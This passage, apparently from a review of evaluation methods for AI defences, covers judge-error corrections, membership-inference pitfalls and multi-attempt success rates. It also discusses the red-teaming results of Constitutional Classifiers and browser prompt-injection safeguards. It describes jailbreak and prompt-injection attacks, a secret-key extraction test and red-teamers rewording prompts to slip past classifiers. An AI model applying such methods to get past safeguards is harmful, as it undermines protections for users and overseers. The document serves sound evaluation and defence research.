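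Datasets that mix harmful and harmless prompts had the same problem. On the six datasets with official test portions, four of which contain a real mixture, leaving out the whole dataset lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 25.4 points. Standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight in training, didn't eliminate the loss.

Shortcuts probably don't explain all of the drop in AUC. Leaving out a dataset can remove the only examples of some kind of attack, which makes the task harder for a legitimate reason. The overall AUC also combines scores from 17 separately trained detectors, whose scales may not match. But a deployed filter has to handle documents from sources its developers never saw, so the lower figure is the better guide to its benefit.

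### Privacy tests that an attacker can pass without the model

Das and colleagues beat published membership inference attacks on eight datasets with blind attacks that often needed only trivial clues. The table shows the share of training examples identified, at a false positive rate of 5% for WikiMIA and 1% for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Difference between members and non-members | Best published attack | Blind attack |
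|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 or after the start of 2023 | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg | Web links in the books' prefaces changed from .htm to .html | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI | A translation program wrote the non-members' captions | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| arXiv, two adjacent months | Slightly different research topics | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The last three datasets were designed to avoid such differences. The Gutenberg set was matched by year of first publication, but not by the date the website added each book.

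Clues like these can make a privacy defence look beneficial when it isn't, as well as hide a real benefit. An attack that uses the model may be picking up the clues, for instance because a language model predicts text about recent events less accurately. A defence that makes the model's confidence scores less precise would weaken that signal and lower the attack's score, even if the attack had never detected membership. Das and colleagues say that results on these datasets can't be trusted, and cite as an example a study by Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2024) on how watermarking affects membership inference.

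A matched control can separate a leak from other causes of an attack's accuracy. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes running the same attack on a "blind" model whose training data included none of the examples in question. Only accuracy above the blind model's counts as evidence of a leak. Measuring a defence's benefit requires applying the defence to the blind model too.

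| Attack accuracy | Model trained on the members | Blind model | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85% | 72% | 13 points |
| With defence | 75% | 62% | 13 points |

The defence lowers the attack's accuracy by ten points, but none of that drop comes from reduced leakage. Someone who compared both the defended and undefended models with the undefended blind model would wrongly conclude that the excess had fallen from 13 points to 3.

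Subtraction like this is only approximate, because the two signals may not add up, and it can't recover much when the blind score is close to 100%. A random split avoids the problem. Researchers who train their own models can pick the members at random from one dataset. For tests on large models, Das and colleagues recommend using models trained on the Pile, a text collection with an official test portion, or on the random samples released by the DataComp and DataComp-LM projects. If the developers filtered the training data, the tester has to filter the non-members exactly the same way.

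Where a random split isn't possible, the tester can at least look for clues first. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025), on methods for making a model forget chosen examples, checks whether a simple classifier can tell the two groups of images apart. *FiMMIA* (2025) runs similar checks on recent text and image benchmarks. It finds severe differences between the groups in most of them and lists only LAION-MI as mostly unaffected. That appears to contradict Das and colleagues, but a dataset can pass one blind test and fail another. The checks on images probably used visual features, while Das and colleagues found their clues in LAION-MI's captions.

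Two recent methods try to correct for the differences instead. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) treats them as confounding, as when the treated patients in a medical study are younger than the untreated ones. *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (2026) proposes using how scores vary with the features of the available non-members to estimate the scores that properly matched non-members would have received. These corrections can adjust only for differences that the chosen features capture, so they would probably miss an unexpected one such as the ending of a web link.

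### One defence, two datasets

Even two sound datasets can lead to different results, as in the experiment by Waheed and colleagues on adversarial training and the inference of race. The table gives the attacker's accuracy at each strength of training, averaged over the two classes so that guessing scores 50%, with standard errors from ten runs.

| Strength of adversarial training | Census data | LFW (faces) |
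|---|---|---|
| None | 58.58 ± 0.88 | 66.80 ± 4.07 |
| 0.01 | 59.64 ± 0.53 | 68.41 ± 6.43 |
| 0.03 | 60.23 ± 0.63 | 68.64 ± 3.65 |
| 0.06 | 60.28 ± 0.31 | 72.37 ± 2.79 |
| 0.10 | 60.60 ± 0.59 | 67.79 ± 5.38 |

On Census, accuracy rises by about 2 points. On LFW, it falls by 4.6 points after the 5.6-point rise discussed earlier. The fall has a standard error of 6.1 points, so, like the rise, it could be due to chance.

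The training was also less effective on LFW than on Census. At a strength of 0.06, the defended Census model classified 80% of attacked records correctly, while the defended LFW model classified only 33% of attacked faces correctly. At 0.10, the LFW figure was 19%, compared with 17% for the undefended model. The last LFW row therefore shows the side effects of a defence that barely improved accuracy on attacked faces.

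Averaging the two datasets would hide these differences. At 0.06, the average rise is 3.6 points, about twice the rise on Census alone. Its standard error is 2.5 points, compared with 0.9 for Census alone, so including LFW makes the estimate less precise. Weighting each dataset by its precision gives a rise of 1.8 points, but only because Census gets about 97% of the weight. Averaging can also cancel opposite changes. When the attacker inferred sex instead of race, accuracy at the strongest setting rose by 2.4 points on Census and fell by 0.8 on LFW, which averages to a rise of 0.8.

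Neither kind of average supports a claim about datasets in general, because each dataset counts as one observation and two are far too few. Treating 1.7 and 5.6 points as a sample of two gives a 95% confidence interval for the mean of about −21 to 28 points.

A results table should have a row for each dataset, with the scores with and without the defence, the difference and its interval, and the number of items and runs. The text can then give the number of datasets on which the defence helped, did harm or made no detectable difference. If readers need a single number, an unweighted average shown with the lowest and highest results is usually better than pooling every item, which gives the most weight to the largest dataset.

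### Choosing the datasets before seeing the scores

Reporting each dataset separately doesn't help if the developer leaves out the unfavourable ones. Fomin's detectors read the model's internal activity either just before the model's reply or at the end of the user's message. On HarmBench, reading just before the reply gave 65% accuracy and reading at the end of the message gave 43%. On LLMail, the figures were 29% and 71% respectively. A developer could therefore make either design look far better by reporting only one dataset's results.

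Before running the defended model, the developer should write down the datasets, the metric and the way of combining results. Choosing datasets by a rule, such as including every public English-language dataset for the stated risk with at least 200 valid items, leaves less room for favouritism than choosing them individually. The rule can exclude datasets on which the undefended model hardly ever fails, since the defence has almost no failures to reduce there, but the baseline must then come from a fresh run to avoid regression to the mean. Chang and colleagues went further by fixing each prediction, and how they would interpret the result, before the experiment. A dataset added later can still be informative if the developer marks it in the table as a later addition.

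If the list of datasets is fixed, developers may start to train on them, deliberately or not, so Beyer and colleagues suggest releasing new test items regularly, perhaps every quarter. Running every dataset in full is expensive, and some published evaluations have used as few as 40 prompts. Beyer and colleagues propose that each dataset include a small, predefined subset for everyday experiments, with the full set reserved for headline claims. They worry that people will come to accept subset results as sufficient, and want reviewers to insist on the full run.

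## Audits of metrics and of the judges that score them

A defence's score can be misleading even when the baseline is fair, the attack is strong and the dataset is sound. The judge that decides which attacks succeeded is usually a language model, and it makes mistakes. Even with a perfect judge, the metric computed from its verdicts can hide important failures or give a good score to a model that has stopped working.

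### How a judge's errors change the measured benefit

Let α be the true share of attacks that succeed. The judge's true positive rate (TPR), or hit rate, is the share of real successes that it flags. Its false positive rate (FPR), or false-alarm rate, is the share of failed attacks that it flags. As Chouldechova and colleagues show, the expected attack success rate (ASR) is then

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

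This equals FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α. If the judge has the same error rates on the defended and undefended systems, the first FPR term cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other, so the measured absolute reduction is the true reduction multiplied by TPR − FPR.

Suppose the invented document filter cuts the true rate of successful injections from 40% to 10%, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%. The measured rates will be 42% and 18%, so the absolute reduction shrinks from 30 points to 24, and the relative reduction from 75% to 57%. Only the false positives distort the relative reduction. With an FPR of zero, both rates would shrink by the same factor, and the measured relative reduction would still be 75% even if the judge missed half of the successes.

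Unequal error rates are more dangerous because they can make a defence appear to help when it has no effect. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge labels 80% of each system's outputs correctly. The expected ASRs are nevertheless 46% and 60%. Those figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. If the first system were a defended version of the second, its developer could report a 14-point benefit that doesn't exist. Checking that the judge is equally accurate on both systems would not reveal the problem.

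Defences can easily cause such differences because they change how a model writes. Beyer and colleagues cite a finding that judges raise more false alarms on models with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal activity when it begins a harmful answer. These false alarms make the defence look worse than it is. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites an experiment in which an apology at the start of an answer shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. If a defence taught a model to apologise and then comply, such a judge might count the answers as safe and make the defence look better than it is.

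### Correcting for the errors

Solving the equation for α gives a correction:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges, with error rates estimated from outputs that people have labelled. For the filtered assistant, it gives (18 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 10%, which is the true rate. Each system needs its own TPR and FPR.

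*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states that the correction requires a nonzero denominator, which rules out a judge that flags failures as often as successes. A small denominator makes the corrected rate less precise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance grows as 1/(TPR − FPR)², so, other things being equal, a difference of 0.2 gives a standard error four times as large as a difference of 0.8. The correction can also produce an impossible rate, such as −2.5% if the filtered assistant's measured ASR were 8%.

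The human labels add uncertainty too. Suppose people label a random sample of 200 of the filtered assistant's outputs and find 20 successes. If the tester uses these labels to estimate the TPR and FPR, the corrected rate has a standard error of about 2.7 points, however many other outputs the judge scores. Ignoring the judge and counting 20 successes in 200 gives a standard error of 2.1 points. Using the judge doesn't make the estimate more precise here because its FPR is as high as the success rate it is supposed to measure. With an FPR of 1%, the corrected rate's standard error would fall to about 1.1 points.

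The tester can use the labels better by sampling flagged and unflagged outputs separately. The judge flags 18% of the filtered assistant's outputs. Half of those are real successes, as are about 1.2% of the unflagged outputs, so the true rate is 0.18 × 50% + 0.82 × 1.2%, or about 10%. If the judge has scored many thousands of outputs, 50 human labels from each group give a standard error of roughly 1.8 points. That is more precise than counting successes in 200 random outputs, and it takes half the labelling. This method also avoids dividing by a small number, which would inflate the error.

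### Two judges and five million answers

Beyer and colleagues ran ten attacks on 25 models, using 300 requests from HarmBench, and scored the resulting 5,269,564 answers with two popular judges, HarmBench's own classifier and one from StrongREJECT, another jailbreak benchmark. The StrongREJECT judge gave lower success rates, as its stricter definition of success would suggest. The gap between the judges varied, with biases of up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models, which distorts comparisons more than a constant gap would. It differed even among four models derived from Mistral 7B, a situation much like comparing a model with its defended version.

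Nobody labelled these answers by hand, so the study can't show which judge was more accurate. A smaller case study by the same group can show this by re-examining a published comparison of two models from 2024, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 313 harmful requests.

| Scored by | o1, unsafe answers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, unsafe answers | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
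| Automated judge | 12.5% | 21.1% | 8.6 points | 0.004 |
| People | 8% | 10% | 2 points | 0.38 |

(Beyer and colleagues estimated the automated figures from a chart.)

The judge overstated Claude's failures by about 11 points and o1's by about 4.5, and this imbalance accounts for most of the apparent difference between them. The 95% interval for the human result runs from about −2.5 to 6.5 points, which makes a gap as large as the judge's unlikely but doesn't show that the models are equally safe.

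### A human audit of flagged answers

*A Coin Flip for Safety* describes a larger human audit. The auditors ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 HarmBench requests, and kept answers that the StrongREJECT judge flagged as harmful. People then rated 6,642 of these answers from 1 (an outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. By the published counts, 1,437 answers were harmful and 5,205 were not, so only 22% of the flagged answers were real successes. (The paper prints the two percentages the other way round, but it also reports that higher ratings were rarer, which fits the counts.)

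The auditors next tested four other judges on 2,746 of these answers, half of them harmful. Accuracy varied with the combination of model and attack and was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the attacker simply asked for the harmful content, HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Combining the judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests they almost all agreed and were still usually wrong.

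The "coin flip" in the title applies only to answers that one judge had already flagged. This selection left out plain refusals, which any competent judge would recognise, so accuracy over all answers is probably much higher. But the flagged answers are the ones counted in a reported ASR, which is badly inflated if most of them are harmless.

The auditors correct each ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are real successes. In one comparison, this correction moves best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request, from the highest ASR to the lowest. However, the corrected figure equals TPR × α, so it leaves out every success that the judge missed. The audit can't estimate the TPR because nobody labelled the unflagged answers.

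Testers also can't use a single precision figure to correct results both with and without a defence, because precision falls when successes become rarer. In the filter example, the judge's precision is 86% without the filter and 50% with it, although its error rates are the same in both cases. A tester who applied 86% to both systems would report about 15% for the filtered assistant instead of 9%.

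To make future evaluations more reliable, the auditors propose using only the 41 requests that the judges scored most accurately, which raises average accuracy to 70%. Some of that improvement may be luck, because they selected the requests using the same accuracy results they report. This set also leaves out risks that are hard to judge, which may be important.

### One defence, three judges

The audit didn't cover added defences, but *DiffuGuard* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2025) scored one with three kinds of judge: Llama Guard (a safety classifier), GPT-4o-mini and people. The defence, also called DiffuGuard, protects diffusion language models, which write by filling in blanks over several rounds. It adds randomness to the choice of which words to fill in first, and rewrites the opening of an answer if the model's internal activity suggests a jailbreak. These are the results for the model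 LLaDA against WildJailbreak, a collection of ready-made jailbreak prompts, and PAD, an attack designed for diffusion models.

| Attack | Judge | ASR, no defence | ASR, defended | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | Llama Guard | 7.75% | 2.45% | 5.3 points | 68% |
| WildJailbreak | People | 22.5% | 6.0% | 16.5 points | 73% |
| WildJailbreak | GPT-4o-mini | 23.95% | 8.5% | 15.5 points | 65% |
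| PAD | Llama Guard | 86.5% | 17.1% | 69.4 points | 80% |
| PAD | People | 91.5% | 21.5% | 70.0 points | 77% |
| PAD | GPT-4o-mini | 93.7% | 24.4% | 69.2 points | 74% |

The defended rows are labelled DiffuGuard, but their GPT-4o-mini figures match the main results for DiffuGuard combined with a "self-reminder", an instruction telling the model to refuse harmful requests. The table therefore measures the benefit of the two combined. As judged by GPT-4o-mini, the ASR on WildJailbreak was 21.0% for DiffuGuard alone, 16.0% for the instruction alone and 8.5% for both.

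On WildJailbreak, the absolute reduction is about three times as large when people judge the answers as when Llama Guard does, but the relative reductions are similar. A judge that misses many harmful answers but raises few false alarms would produce this pattern. Llama Guard flagged about a third as many answers as people did when the defence was off, and about two fifths as many when it was on. GPT-4o-mini flagged slightly more answers than people did in both cases, and extra false alarms would explain why its relative reduction is the smallest.

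The judges also used different criteria. The human reviewers assessed whether the model had tried to refuse, whereas Llama Guard checks for unsafe content. An answer that neither refuses nor contains anything dangerous counts as a success only by the reviewers' criterion, so some of the gap may come from different definitions of success rather than from error.

People reviewed only 200 answers from each dataset, so the 95% interval for the 16.5-point reduction they found runs from about 10 to 23 points. That range includes GPT-4o-mini's result but not Llama Guard's. Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini agrees strongly with people, but they publish only total rates. Two judges can flag the same number of answers and disagree about which ones, so the totals can't show how often GPT-4o-mini was right. The case for a large benefit against PAD is stronger, because the reduction was 69 or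 70 points according to all three judges.

### One attempt or a hundred

If each independent attempt to attack a given request succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The benefit of a defence that lowers p from 0.10 to 0.01 therefore depends heavily on k.

| Attempts | No defence | Defended | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
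| 1 | 10% | 1% | 9 points | 90% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 9.6% | 55.6 points | 85% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 63.4% | 36.6 points | 37% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 99.996% | 0.004 points | 0.004% |

The absolute reduction first grows and then disappears, so a developer who chose k after seeing the results could also choose the size of the benefit.

The formula holds for a single request, and using an average p across requests can be very misleading. Li and colleagues tested five attempts per request with PAD, at different sampling temperatures. For the defended LLaDA model, the ASR rose from 24.4% with one attempt to 36.0% with five, whereas applying the formula with p = 24.4% would give 75%. The gap is probably because the attack nearly always works on some requests and almost never on others, so repeating it adds little. Evaluators therefore need to measure the success rate over k attempts directly.

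Chouldechova and colleagues found that the chance of at least one success in many attempts can change while the average success rate per attempt stays about the same. They sampled 49 answers from Llama 2 to each of 100 harmful requests, at each of many settings. The average stayed at around 20%, except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests that had almost never worked began to work occasionally.

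A defence could have the same effect. Suppose that without it 10% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, so the ASR is 10% for any number of attempts. With the defence, every request succeeds on 5% of attempts. The defence halves the ASR for one attempt but raises it to 92% for fifty attempts.

Beyer and colleagues point out that the judge's false alarms also add up over repeated attempts. If a defence stops every attack but the judge wrongly flags 1% of answers, independently each time, 63% of requests will appear to succeed within 100 attempts. A perfect judge would give the same score to a defence that lets 1% of attempts through. The tester can tell the two cases apart by reading only the flagged answers.

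### Averages and the most exposed person

An average over requests or people can hide a total failure for one of them. Aerni and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately absurd privacy defence called "name and shame". It releases only a single number, which is 1 if one particular person's record was in the training data and 0 if it wasn't. Everyone has complete privacy except that person, who has none.

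Membership inference tests usually report the share of training records that an attacker identifies (here also called the TPR) at a low rate of false accusations (the FPR). Over a dataset D with |D| records, name and shame satisfies

TPR ≤ FPR + 1/|D|.

For every record but one, the attacker can only guess, so the true positive rate (TPR) equals the false positive rate (FPR). The exposed record can raise the overall TPR by at most 1/|D|, where |D| is the number of records. With 50,000 records and an FPR of 0.1%, the TPR is at most 0.102%, barely above chance. Adding more records makes the defence look better, even though the same person is still exposed.

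Ordinary models have a milder version of this problem. Aerni and colleagues trained 20,000 undefended models on random halves of the CIFAR-10 training images and measured how easily an attacker could identify each image as training data. At an FPR of 0.1%, the attacker's true positive rate was 4% on the standard average but 99.9% for the most vulnerable image. The most exposed images included mislabelled ones, such as people labelled "truck", and unusual ones, such as a boat on land. The average over the 500 most vulnerable images was only 63%, because vulnerability falls quickly after the first few.

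Few developers can train 20,000 models, so the researchers propose planting 500 "canaries", artificial examples designed to be about as exposed as the worst real one, and measuring the attack only on those. With 64 models, this gives 32,000 observations, enough to measure an FPR of 0.1%. Images with random wrong labels work well for ordinary training because the model can't learn a general rule that fits them and has to memorise each one. The canaries have to suit the defence, though, and these work badly against one that mostly ignores labels. In the comparison of five privacy defences with DP-SGD, scores on canaries revealed leaks that didn't show up in the averages.

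Privacy is promised to each individual, so a claim that a defence keeps that promise needs the worst case as well as the average. The average is still useful because a worst-case score alone would show no benefit from a defence that protects everyone but one person. A company also needs the average rate to estimate how many injections to expect next month.

### Scores that reward a useless model

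A model that ignores its input can get excellent scores on some metrics. If a classifier gives every face the same label, altering a photograph can't change its answer. A thief can copy it perfectly, and an attacker can't learn from its answers who was in the training data. It also has equal error rates for every group of people.

The face classifier that Waheed and colleagues gave the strongest adversarial training may be close to this. The table compares it with a model that always gives the most common label, assuming that 66% of the faces have that label.

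| Metric | Constant model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66% | 66.0% |
| Robust accuracy | 66% | 59.7% |
| Fidelity of a stolen copy | 100% | 99.7% |
| Correct fidelity | 66% | 66.0% |

Robust accuracy was 74.8%, 55.1% and 45.8% at the three weaker settings, falling as the test attack grew stronger along with the training. It rose again at the strongest setting, even though the attack was stronger still. The undefended model scored 17.1% against that attack, 43 points lower than the defended model. This was the largest gain in robust accuracy on this dataset, and it came from the least accurate model. In the same group's experiment on inferring race, training at the same nominal strength left accuracy at 81% but raised robust accuracy by only two points.

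The evidence for near-constant predictions is strong but indirect, because the paper doesn't give the share of faces with the most common label. Robust accuracy also has a ± value of 13.6 points, which suggests that some runs did not collapse. (The paper describes its ± values as standard errors, but over ten runs a standard error of 13.6 would require at least one robust accuracy above 87%, from models that got only about 66% of unaltered faces right. This one is probably a standard deviation.)

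Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, would expose the problem, since a model that always predicts the same class scores 50% when there are two classes. The equivalent check for a chatbot is how often it gives useful answers to harmless requests.

### Checking the judge on both systems

Beyer and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new defence check the judge by hand on a small sample, such as 100 outputs. To support a claim about benefit, the tester needs samples from both the defended and undefended systems, each with flagged and unflagged outputs. Shuffling the outputs and hiding which system wrote each one keeps reviewers' hopes for the defence from influencing their labels. If the judge's error rates differ between the two systems, the tester should estimate each system's success rate from the human labels and publish these estimates beside the judge's.

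The reviewers need a written definition of success before the test begins. A precise definition can still be useless. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining a response as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". A workable definition must specify whether partial compliance counts, and whether instructions that wouldn't work count. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, malicious code that fails to run could still be rated harmful, because the auditors rated willingness to comply. The judge should also read the whole answer, since earlier research found that measured success rates vary with answer length.

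A developer who tries many versions of a defence and keeps the one with the lowest judged ASR will tend to pick a version whose outputs the judge misclassifies. Using a different judge for the final test reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, because judges often share weaknesses.

The second metric should be one that would get worse if the suspected artefact were real. For a fall in single-attempt ASR, the tester should also report ASR over many attempts. For a rise in robust accuracy, the tester should also report balanced accuracy. The tester should choose both the main metric and the second one in advance.

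Human reviewers can't read five million answers, and Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that automated judges, though imperfect, are the only practical option at that scale. Human reviewers also make mistakes. The *Coin Flip* auditors reviewed 90 labelling assignments and agreed with 95% of the labels. If reviewers wrongly marked 5% of safe answers as harmful, a defence that stopped every attack would still have a measured ASR of 5%. When the defended rate is that low, a second person should check every answer the first marks as a successful attack.

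## How developers and papers report benefits in practice

Surveys have counted some of the omissions described so far, and a few developers publish results with and without their safeguards. Neither kind of source gives readers everything they need, but both show which details are often left out.

### What surveys have counted

Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, looked for nine pitfalls in 72 papers on language models and security from eight leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. About half of the papers study the security of the models themselves, and the rest use models for tasks such as finding vulnerable code. Two reviewers read each paper independently, then settled their disagreements. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers openly discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls the reviewers found. Six of the nine pitfalls matter most for claims about defences.

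| Pitfall | Papers fully or partly affected | Papers likely affected | Papers that discuss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't identify the exact model | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| Test data may have leaked into training | 20 | 27 | 10 |
| Extends conclusions to untested models | 33 | 1 | 5 |
| Uses one prompt for every model, or an inadequate one | 18 | 5 | 5 |
| Model may rely on irrelevant features | 5 | 17 | 2 |
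| Uses a language model's labels without checking them | 14 | 1 | 9 |

The reviewers' agreement was moderate, with an average Fleiss' κ (agreement beyond chance) of 0.55, although only 25 of 648 decisions had to go to a larger group. The counts for leaked data and irrelevant features are the least certain, since most of those cases are only "likely". The leakage count calls for further caution because, when Evertz and colleagues asked seven models to complete code and commit messages from a popular public dataset, none reproduced a single item. But when they deliberately added a fifth of the test set to the training data, a detector's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.08 to 0.11.

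The most common pitfall can produce a false benefit by itself. Evertz and colleagues gave models a secret key, told them to keep it confidential and made 1,000 attempts to extract it. Two versions sold as GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.6% and 16.1% of attempts. A developer who measured the baseline on the version with the higher rate and the defence on the other would report a 71% reduction even if the defence had no effect.

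An open model's baseline can also depend on which compressed copy is tested. Many people run models whose weights have been rounded to fewer bits to save memory. Two distributors' 4-bit copies of CodeLlama 7B had attack success rates (ASRs) of 15.5% and 58.2%, although the uncompressed versions scored 18.2% and 19.4%. "CodeLlama 7B, no defence" is therefore an incomplete description of a baseline.

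None of the nine pitfalls concerns missing seeds, intervals or baselines. The nearest count comes from Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmark papers. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reports that only 16% of those papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These papers introduce benchmarks, so the figure is at best a hint about defence papers. Software may partly explain the low rate. Arawjo notes that industry evaluation tools such as promptfoo and Weave didn't calculate uncertainty when the evalstats paper appeared.

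### One defence, three refusal rates

Developers can measure things that outside researchers can't, such as how often a safeguard blocks real customers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a defence built at Anthropic against jailbreaks that seek help with weapons. One classifier checks the user's message and another checks the answer as the model produces it. Both are trained on synthetic examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

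The main result is a fall in jailbreak success from 86% to under 5%, at a cost of 0.38 percentage points more refusals and 23.7% more computation. That's already better reporting than usual, because it gives both rates and two costs. But the paper covers three versions of the defence, and their results are easy to mix up. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

| Version | Weapons covered | ASR without classifiers | ASR with classifiers | Ordinary traffic refused |
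|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | CBRN | 14% | 0.5% | About 44% |
| Improved | CBRN | 14% | Below 0.5% | About 1.7% |
| Improved | Chemical | 86% | Below 5% | 0.38 points more than without |

Only the prototype faced sustained attack by people. An estimated 183 active participants spent about 4,720 hours on it (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), for rewards of up to $15,000. None of the attacks in their 113 reports got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model gives. That result is impressive, but the prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic, so nobody could have deployed it. The abstract does attribute the red-teaming to "an early" version, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that the system that withstood 3,000 hours of attacks raised refusals by only 0.38 points.

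The two baselines, 14% and 86%, come from different sets of prompts. The first set is a sample of the red-teamers' attempts. Many red-teamers had reworded their questions to get past the classifiers, and Sharma and colleagues think this is why the prompts seldom produced harmful answers even from an unguarded model. For the second set, the researchers removed prompts that failed against a model with no safety training, which raises the baseline. The relative reduction is about 95% on both sets, but the absolute reduction is 13.5 points on the first and more than 81 on the second.

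These figures are also less certain than they look. The 86% comes from 5,681 attempts on only ten questions, and the error bars are calculated as if every attempt were independent. The 0.38-point increase in refusals was measured on 5,000 real conversations, so it amounts to 19 of them. If the classifiers only ever add refusals, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.24 to 0.59 points. That is precise enough to rule out an increase of several percentage points on ordinary traffic, though Sharma and colleagues say the increase is larger for questions about chemistry.

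### One vulnerability in 198,000 queries

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. Its classifier reads each answer together with the question, which makes coded language harder to hide. To save computation, a very lightweight detector inside the model screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to that classifier. Paid red-teamers attacked this system and three earlier ones. The researchers counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever one attack got at least half-detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

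| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million queries (95% interval) | Live traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 19 (10 to 32) | 0.073% | 100% |
| Question and answer read together | 2 | 226,000 | 9 (1 to 32) | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 9 (3 to 21) | 0.036% | 28% |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 5 (0.1 to 28) | 0.050% | 3.5% |

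The saving in computation is clear, but the gain in robustness is uncertain because it rests on so few events. The paper gives the rates without uncertainty intervals. The intervals in the table are calculated from the published counts, assuming that every query is independent, and they all overlap. If the production system were no more robust than the previous generation, a result at least this favourable to it would still occur about 15% of the time. The true uncertainty is larger, because queries from one red-teamer aren't independent and the two systems guarded different models.

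The abstract says that refusal rates have fallen dramatically, and the text compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the earlier paper, which would be a fall of 87%. But the 0.38% comes from a different version with different thresholds. The previous-generation system in the table had a refusal rate of 0.073%, so the like-for-like fall is 32%. The two intermediate systems had lower refusal rates than the final one.

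The 0.05% figure is unusually good evidence because it comes from a month-long shadow deployment, in which the classifiers judged live conversations in the background. It's also an upper limit on the false alarm rate, since some of the flagged conversations were presumably real attempts to misuse the model.

Neither paper had people attack an unguarded model with the same effort, so the red-teaming hours measure how hard the defended system is to break, not how much the defence adds. Even that measure depends on the attackers. A footnote in the successor paper reports that nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside it did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

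### Safeguards switched on and off

An Anthropic page on prompt injection in web browsing comes closer to a proper baseline. It gives the attack success rate (ASR) against four models without safeguards, with the old safeguards, and with improved ones. An adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment.

| Model | Model only | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
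| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

For Opus 4.5, the improved safeguards cut the attack success rate by 6.6 percentage points, a relative reduction of 83%. The old safeguards cut it by 0.4 points, which could easily be chance.

Results for every combination of model and safeguards are important for separating the two effects. A customer who moved from Sonnet 4 with the old safeguards to Opus 4.5 with the new ones would see a fall from 10.7% to 1.4%, or 9.3 percentage points. If the model changes first, it accounts for 3.1 points and the safeguards for 6.2. If the safeguards change first, they account for 8.7 points and the model for 0.6. A developer who published only the 10.7% and 1.4% figures could credit either change with the whole improvement.

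Each percentage is a share of attempts, with about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts per cell. If every environment received all 100 attempts, there were only about 22 to 32 environments, and a confidence interval based on attempts would be far too narrow. A rate of 1.4% per attempt could mean that the attacker eventually succeeded in every environment or in hardly any.

Reporting several attempt budgets removes that ambiguity. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two rates would have been 38% and 99%, so extrapolating from the single-attempt rate would have overstated them. All three rates are for one configuration, so they can't show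 how much any safeguard contributed.

News reports can also mislabel figures like these. VentureBeat lists the 4.7% under "coding", but the contents page of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5, the report a developer publishes with a new model, puts Gray Swan's benchmark under tool use and has a separate entry for coding. VentureBeat's comparison also lists the results for OpenAI's GPT-5, o3 and o1 at 100 attempts as "Not published".

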